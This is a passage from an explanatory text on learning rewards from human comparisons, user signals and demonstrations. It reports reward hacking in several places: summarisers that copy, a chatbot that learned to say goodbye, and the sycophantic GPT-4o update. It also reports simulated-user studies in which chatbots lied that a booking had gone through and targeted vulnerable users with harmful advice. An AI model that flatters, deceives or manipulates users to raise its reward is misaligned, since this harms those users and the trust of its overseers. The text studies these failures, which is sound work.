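Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected far more judgements, about 60,000 for each of two summarisation tasks. One task used the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The other used Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), in which the posters had added their own short summaries. Labellers chose the best of four summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, against it with a KL penalty. They kept collecting choices on the model's latest summaries and retraining the reward model.

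Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers called these suspiciously good results worrisome. The model had become what they called a "smart copier". It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts, and 98% on news articles. It did choose what to copy. For example, it used the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Even so, labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

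Copying helps accuracy because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for unsupported statements. The copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. A model trained to imitate the reference summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together. The instructions told labellers to mark down summaries with information that was not in the text but did not tell them to mark down copying, so training favoured copying as the easiest way to be accurate.

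Ziegler and colleagues suspected a second cause, that labellers were saving time by mainly looking for copied sentences, which are quick to check against the article. The researchers failed to notice this in time because judgements arrived continuously during training. On the Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time (chance would give 25%). If this was the cause, a more accurate reward model would not have helped, because it would have predicted the labellers' shortcut more accurately.

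Later evidence partly supports the labellers. When Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison on news articles with better-trained labellers, the first three sentences again beat the references, averaging 6.23 out of 7 for quality against 5.54. Adjusting for their greater length reduced their score to 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases where the gap was largest. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. For years, ROUGE had scored summaries by their resemblance to these references, which were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

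### Training on comparisons of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labelling. They trained their main models on Reddit posts, where copying sentences does badly, and kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them feedback. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. On one set of comparisons between pairs of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

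The training had three steps, which the team repeated as the project went on:

1. Collect pairs of summaries of the same post, from the current policy, earlier policies and the references, and ask a labeller which is better. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.
2. Train a reward model to predict the labellers' choices.
3. Starting from a model that had learned to imitate the references, train the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty. The reward comes only once, when the summary is complete.

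A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the references won 43% of the time. With 6.7 billion parameters, the model trained on comparisons won about 70%. Part of this gain came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries within the limit. After correcting statistically for length, the larger of these models still won about 65%. In separate ratings, 45% of its summaries got the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references. The biggest improvement over imitation was in coverage.

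The larger model could also summarise news, though its summarisation training had used only Reddit posts. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size that had imitated Reddit summaries scored 4.41, and one that had imitated the news references scored 5.40. The model trained on comparisons came close to the news-trained one even though its summaries were shorter, averaging 175 characters against 300. This suggests that it had learned something about summaries in general from the comparisons, not only the habits of Reddit users.

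Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of running one graphics processor for about 320 days. Because the project needed so much labour and computing, the researchers could not test whether it would have worked as well to have labellers spend the same hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate.

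### What the reward model got right and wrong

The learned reward model catches some errors that ROUGE misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in summaries, as in the invented sentence about the library and the council, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained on comparisons. The reward model's rankings matched 62% of the time on those latter pairs.

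The reward model had its own biases, however. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller reward model had also learned to favour summaries that ask for advice, because many Reddit posts do. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The question was never appropriate there, but the model scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time.

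Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could train against such a reward before its errors made the summaries worse. Using an earlier reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the references. The summaries improved with light training, but as training went further, the reward model's predicted preference rate kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and then fell. For the most heavily trained policies, the reward was anti-correlated with what people preferred.

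The samples from the far end are barely English. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and went on to swear and beg for help. For other posts, on topics from gymnastics to social networks, it wrote almost the same sentence with a few nouns changed. Each sample still conveyed the rough gist of the post. This policy's KL divergence from the starting policy was 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies.

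Optimising for ROUGE also improves summaries at first and then makes them worse. The researchers had an imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, using either ROUGE or one of several reward models. As the number of summaries rose, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the reward models. Learning the reward therefore allowed much more useful optimisation, but the optimisation still had to stop before quality fell.

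### Judging a summary of a book nobody has read

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but would have to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that collecting judgements this way would cost more than 50 times as much per data point. They considered rewarding qualities that are easier to measure, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, but expected such proxies to be further from what people want.

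They solved this by dividing the job into pieces small enough to judge. A fixed procedure cuts the book into passages, and a model from the GPT-3 family summarises each one. The model then summarises about 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and repeats this with the results until one summary covers the whole book. Three rounds of combining are enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words. The model also gets as many of the preceding summaries as fit in its input, so that it can follow the story. At every level, labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained the model much as Stiennon and colleagues had.

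The labellers could work quickly without having read the book. The tree of summaries also lets a reader check a suspicious claim by following it down to the original passage. But a labeller comparing summaries near the top of the tree works from other summaries, which may already be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the first chapter mentions a letter that turns out in the last chapter to explain the whole plot. A summary of the first chapter that omits the letter can look good to someone who has read only that chapter. It also gets its full reward, because Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward or penalty down from the levels above.

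The finished summaries have faults of this kind. They include important events from the books, but Wu and colleagues report that the summaries often leave out important details or miss the broader context. The summaries matched the quality of those written by people for about 5% of books.

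## What happens when the people using a system supply its reward?

Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of paid labelling to learn a reward for summaries. A company with a popular product gets judgements for free from its users, who press thumbs-up buttons, keep chatting or leave, and watch some videos and skip others. If the company trains its system on these reactions, the system can raise its reward by serving people better, but also by flattering them, misleading them or changing what they want.

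Each kind of reaction leaves something out.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one response | Errors the user didn't notice, and the views of everyone who pressed neither button |
| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | A response that pleased someone | Useful answers that move nobody |
| Continued conversation | The user wrote again | Whether the user was interested or still waiting for a usable answer |
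| Accepted suggestion, such as a line of code | The user kept the text | Whether the text later turned out to be wrong |
| Return visit | The user came back | Which response brought them back, and whether they are glad of the habit |

These signals can fail as rewards in three ways. The signal may not measure satisfaction. Someone who gets a complete answer may close the app, while someone who gets a poor one may write back to complain, so a reward for continued conversation favours the poor answer. Users may also be satisfied with something they wouldn't endorse on reflection, as when a chatbot encourages a plan to quit a job in anger. And the system can change its users. If outrage keeps people watching, a video feed can earn more reward by making them easier to outrage, even if each click reflects what they want at that moment.

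Choosing a better signal helps when the current one doesn't measure satisfaction. Asking people later, or asking what they want instead of watching what they click, helps when they would regret their approval. In an audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues (2023) compared engagement ranking with users' stated preferences (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Neither choosing a better signal nor changing how people are asked is enough when the system changes people, because the answers then come from people it has already changed.

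### The case for user signals

Companies still have good reasons to use these signals. They cost nothing to collect, so a company can keep training without waiting for paid annotators. They also come from the people the product is for. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that paid annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgements may not match what ordinary users care about.

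User signals are also more current than annotators' labels, which go out of date quickly. Meta's CharacterFlywheel project trains AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.2% in October's, where guessing would give 50%. In a live test, reinforcement learning on conversations from the latest model produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on conversations from older versions.

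### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues used reactions to train the Meta AI chatbot. They chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message, because they wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They had checked which first-day reactions predicted that a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

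This is weak support for using hearts as a reward. Satisfied users may both send hearts and come back, without either causing the other. Hearts also appear on only about 0.1% of messages. If the ratio is the share of messages with a heart, a rise of ten percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, each with up to ten turns of conversation before it. They labelled a response $s = 1$ if it had received a heart and $s = 0$ otherwise, and included enough hearts to make up 10% of the data. The model outputs a probability $p$ of a heart, and training minimises

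$$L = -s\log p - (1 - s)\log(1 - p)$$

which is large when the model is confident and wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user normally sees and rates only one. In a side experiment on a public dataset, single ratings cost about 3% in accuracy at ranking two responses, compared with training on pairs. A bigger problem is that a zero usually means only that nobody pressed anything.

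Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts also predicted the change in how often live users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which users rarely like.

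For this reason, Han and colleagues combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

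| Weight on Love | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 with one model and 1,280 with the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same user can send many. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger. Both models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

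The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users returning, but training on them made the chatbot end conversations early.

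They limited the problem by keeping the weight low. They also suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but left this for later work.

### Four biases in user signals

The CharacterFlywheel researchers trained similar models to predict hearts, thumbs up and down, written feedback, and whether a user would reply within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and replies agreed well with their main reward model, which they had trained on annotators' rankings. Even so, they judged the user-signal models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

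- Users tend not to rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer that follows it. A model of thumbs-up therefore prefers a long answer to a useful question.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the response.
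- The models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A user who was already happy makes the next response look good.

Their twelfth version made them more cautious. On user conversations, a reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin. But in the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, a case of over-optimisation.

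They used the predictions of replies and thumbs-up only to rank samples. For each prompt, a model writes several responses, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. A biased signal has less influence here than in reinforcement learning, because it only affects which of the responses the model already produces are chosen, and the chosen examples are mixed with other training data. In reinforcement learning, each update makes high-scoring responses more common, and the next round starts from the updated model, so a small bias can grow.

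Ranking alone doesn't prevent this, though. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four samples during training, but they repeated the process for about 10,000 steps. The protection probably comes from using the signal sparingly.

User behaviour still guides the CharacterFlywheel project in other ways. Its annotators rank responses by how engaging they are, and the researchers test new versions on live users for a week and measure how many engage and how much. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch improved engagement. These tests can reveal that a reward model predicts engagement badly, but they don't show whether more engagement is good for users.

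### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o whose training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

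The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still scores 0.4 higher overall. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher.

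OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share the bias of a reward based on thumbs ratings. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial results were positive, and later called this "the wrong call."

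The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second, on 2 May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

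OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post gives the weights of the signals or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much of the change came from user feedback.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes sycophancy worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose that a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability $p$ and corrects it otherwise. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Write $m_1$ for the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses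 and $m_0$ for the average over its corrections. The new probability of agreeing is

$$p' = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1 - p)\, m_0}$$

which is higher than $p$ exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time at first, and every agreeing response earns 1 point more than every correction. Training with $\lambda = 1$ raises agreement to 40%, and a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ raises it to 65%. A model that almost never agrees at first changes little, because there is hardly anything to amplify.

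When training is light, only the average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average. Under heavier training, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose corrections all earn 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. Corrections then earn more on average (0.5 against 0.3), so light training ($\lambda = 10$) reduces agreement very slightly. Heavier training ($\lambda = 1$) raises agreement from 20% to 31%. A company that tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

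The paper traces these reward gaps to the people who judge the responses. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they pick an agreeing response over a correction. They may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens when a chatbot user clicks thumbs-up. They didn't test this conjecture.

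The researchers measured the gap between the scores that open-source reward models give to agreeing and correcting responses. They took a set of factual questions, added a user's mistake to each, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

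Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$c = \max\left(0,\ \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example where agreement earns 1 extra point, the penalty is exactly 1 point, and agreement stays at 20%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

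The researchers proved this but did not train a model with the penalty. They note that in 2024 Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to select among samples. A company using the penalty in a product would need software to detect when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it, and a model in training could learn to exploit that software's errors. The penalty also does not remove the sycophancy the starting model already has.

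### Manipulating simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot might learn beyond flattery. They started with Llama 3 8B, a model with safety training, and had other language models play users and provide feedback. In each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations rated especially good or bad, then collected new conversations.

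Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users rated the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted approval for them. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

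Most real people probably wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users respond well to it. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while treating the rest properly. Giving everyone the harmful advice would have lost it reward with the other 98%. The descriptions implied that the targeted users were gullible, but the targeting persisted when the researchers left that out. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output.

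This kind of harm is easy to miss in averages, because even if the chatbot misled every vulnerable user, only one conversation in fifty would show it. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the targeted model scored about the same as the model before training.

Adding conventional safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect.

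These experiments used simulated users, so they show what training can produce from such feedback, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues say that one of their settings is unrealistic. In it, users who take harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly.

### Recommenders that change what people want

Flattery and lies exploit the preferences users already have. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos people see, can also increase its reward by changing those preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users, whose preferences they could measure exactly.

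Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users mostly chose items close to it. Their preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the system to keep offering. The researchers also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, so that the system could get more engagement from anyone who moved there.

They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They also trained a long-term recommender whose objective instead gave equal weight to three ways of valuing the same items: by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the total value under each.

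| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, changed objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best of the three when judged by users' current preferences, which are all that an engagement figure measures. It did so by shifting nearly everyone's preferences to the same part of the circle, and the items it chose were worth about nothing by users' initial preferences. The changed objective reduced engagement by 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to where they began. Most of this benefit remained when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned only from records of what people had seen and chosen, as a real company would have to do.

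Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their baselines are also debatable, because people's tastes can change for good reasons. A recommender trained to stay near someone's initial preferences has less incentive to introduce them to music they would come to love.

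The simulation also complicates the plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Considering later satisfaction can correct for praise that users soon regret, but it also gives a system more to gain from changing the users. When Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots over conversations of up to ten steps, harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for optimizing long-term reward improve.

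## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations?

A system can't influence demonstrations that were recorded before its training began, though it can sway users who rate it. Demonstrations also suit tasks that people can do but can't express as a formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance to the next car, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

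The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the action the demonstrator chose in each state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward.

Copying gives no guidance in states the demonstrator never visited, and a driver on a highway meets different traffic every time. Abbeel and Ng compared copying with inferring a reward on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. The copying policy repeated the demonstrator's action on squares where one was recorded and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than a policy trained on an inferred reward. Copying requires learning an action for each of the 16,384 squares, while inferring the reward requires learning only 64 numbers. However, the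 reward-based method also had the advantage of a solver with an exact model of how the grid worked.

### A reward of zero fits any behaviour

In the corridor of five squares, always walking forward is optimal if the robot loses a point for each step and gains 100 for arriving. It is also optimal if the robot loses a point for each step and gains nothing for arriving. If every reward is zero, all behaviour is equally good, so walking forward is optimal again. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, but a policy trained on it learns nothing.

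Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their condition. Write $R$ for the list of rewards for each state, $P_{1}$ for the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's action in each state, and $P_a$ for those under some other action. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action,

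$$(P_{1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{1})^{-1} R$ lists the expected return from each state if the robot follows the demonstrator's policy. The condition therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero in every state satisfies it, since both sides are then zero.

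Ng and Russell added two preferences to choose among the remaining rewards. The reward should make the demonstrated action better than the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be small, with a value of zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard method, can efficiently find the reward that best satisfies both. These preferences are sensible, but nothing in the demonstrations supports them.

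### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get a good policy without settling which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For driving, the features record which lane the car is in and how close the nearest car is. The expected return of a policy is then

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

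where $\mu(\pi)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average. If a policy's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its return is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's too. This holds for every set of weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, so nobody needs to know the true ones.

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
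2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a person can pick a policy from the collection, or the system can pick one at random at the start of each run, using probabilities chosen to bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's.

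Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the careful style and 0.234 for a style that involved trying to hit other cars. In the second of these, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the learned policy 13%. In a third style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weight on collisions was 0.009, which taken literally means that the driver slightly preferred to crash. The learned policy still copied the style well, because the guarantee covers the policy and not the weights.

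That guarantee can also require a lot of data. With 15 features, as in the simulator, it takes up to about 19,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the largest possible return with 95% probability. One demonstration was enough in the simulator, so the bound is very conservative.

### Allowing for mistakes

A demonstrator who sometimes errs may not be optimal for any sensible reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by applying the choice model to each action. They assumed that the demonstrator picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

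$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a, R)}$$

where $Q^*$ is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ does the job of $\beta$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the demonstrations is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability it assigns to the demonstrated actions.

The demonstrations now count against the zero reward, because it predicts that the demonstrator moves at random, and so forward half the time. Suppose another candidate predicts a forward move 73% of the time in the corridor. Ten forward moves in a row then shift the odds in favour of that candidate by a factor of $(0.73/0.5)^{10}$, or about 44.

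Ramachandran and Amir's method infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, which captures the uncertainty when several rewards fit the demonstrations. They proved that the best policy under this uncertainty is the optimal policy for the average reward. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, in which the demonstrator is perfect and the prior favours rewards close to zero. The drawback is that the method takes a lot of computation, since the algorithm has to evaluate many candidate rewards and keep track of the optimal policy for each.

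Applying the choice model one action at a time can give equally good paths different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work, and the first two start on the same road. A driver who picks at random among equally good actions takes the shared road half the time, then picks again where the two routes split, so the routes have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the model to whole paths instead, which gives each route a probability of one third.

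They arrived at this from feature matching. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's average features, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason found in the data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that still matches. When the environment has no randomness, it has the form

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

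where $f(\zeta)$ is the total of each feature along path $\zeta$, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the choice model with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. To fit the weights, a computer raises the log-probability of the demonstrated paths. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average of the features under the model, so the gradient is

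$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim P}\left[f(\zeta)\right]$$

the demonstrated features minus the expected features. If the demonstrator uses motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways rises. When the two averages agree, learning stops.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. Their model of the road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by features such as speed, number of lanes and type of turn. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and the best result from the action-by-action model was 77.7%. Most of the gain over predicting the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences,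 and modeling whole paths instead of single actions added only about one percentage point.

### One choice between two routes

A small invented example shows how much the answer depends on the assumed $\beta$. Route A has a length of 4 and no rough ground. Route B has a length of 2 and one rough stretch. Let the reward be minus the length, minus $w$ for each rough stretch, so that A is worth $-4$ and B is worth $-2 - w$. A demonstrator takes A 80% of the time. The choice model requires

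$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(w - 2)}} = 0.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = 2 + \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, $w$ is 3.39, and with $\beta = 2$ it is 2.69. A demonstrator who never makes mistakes would use both routes only if they valued them equally, so $w$ would be 2.

The gradient rule reaches the same result. With $\beta = 1$ and $w$ starting at 0, the model gives the short route a probability of 88%, which means an average of 0.88 rough stretches per trip. The demonstrations average 0.2. The gap of 0.68 raises $w$, and with a step size of 1 the next values are 0.68, 1.27 and 1.74. The increases shrink as the gap closes, and $w$ settles at 3.39.

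The choice of $\beta$ can change what a robot does when it uses the reward somewhere new. Suppose it comes to a junction where avoiding one rough stretch adds 3 to the length. With $w = 3.39$ it takes the detour, and with $w = 2.69$ it drives over the rough ground, even though both weights come from the same demonstrations.

An observer who can also record choices between two smooth routes can estimate $\beta$ instead of assuming it, provided that the demonstrator is equally careful on both kinds of road. If the smooth routes have lengths 2 and 4, a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the shorter one 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 2$ takes it 98% of the time.

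### Rewards from neural networks

The taxi model relied on a map and a hand-written list of features. A robot that learns from joint angles or camera images has no such map of what its actions lead to, and its reward is better represented by a neural network $r_\theta$. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that algorithms derived from the maximum entropy method have scaled to such problems, whereas Bayesian ones have not.

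The gradient keeps its form. Training raises the network's reward on the demonstrations and lowers it on the behaviour that the current reward would produce. The difficulty is to obtain samples of that behaviour, which in principle means solving a new reinforcement learning problem after every small change to the reward. *Guided cost learning*, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, avoids this by training a policy alongside the reward:

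1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the reward network so that the demonstrations score higher and the policy's trajectories score lower. Weights on the trajectories correct for the difference between what the policy does and what the current reward implies.
3. Train the policy a little further on the new reward, and repeat.

This resembles a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real examples. Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), also from 2016, uses a discriminator directly. The discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the demonstrator, and the policy receives more reward for states and actions with a higher $D$.

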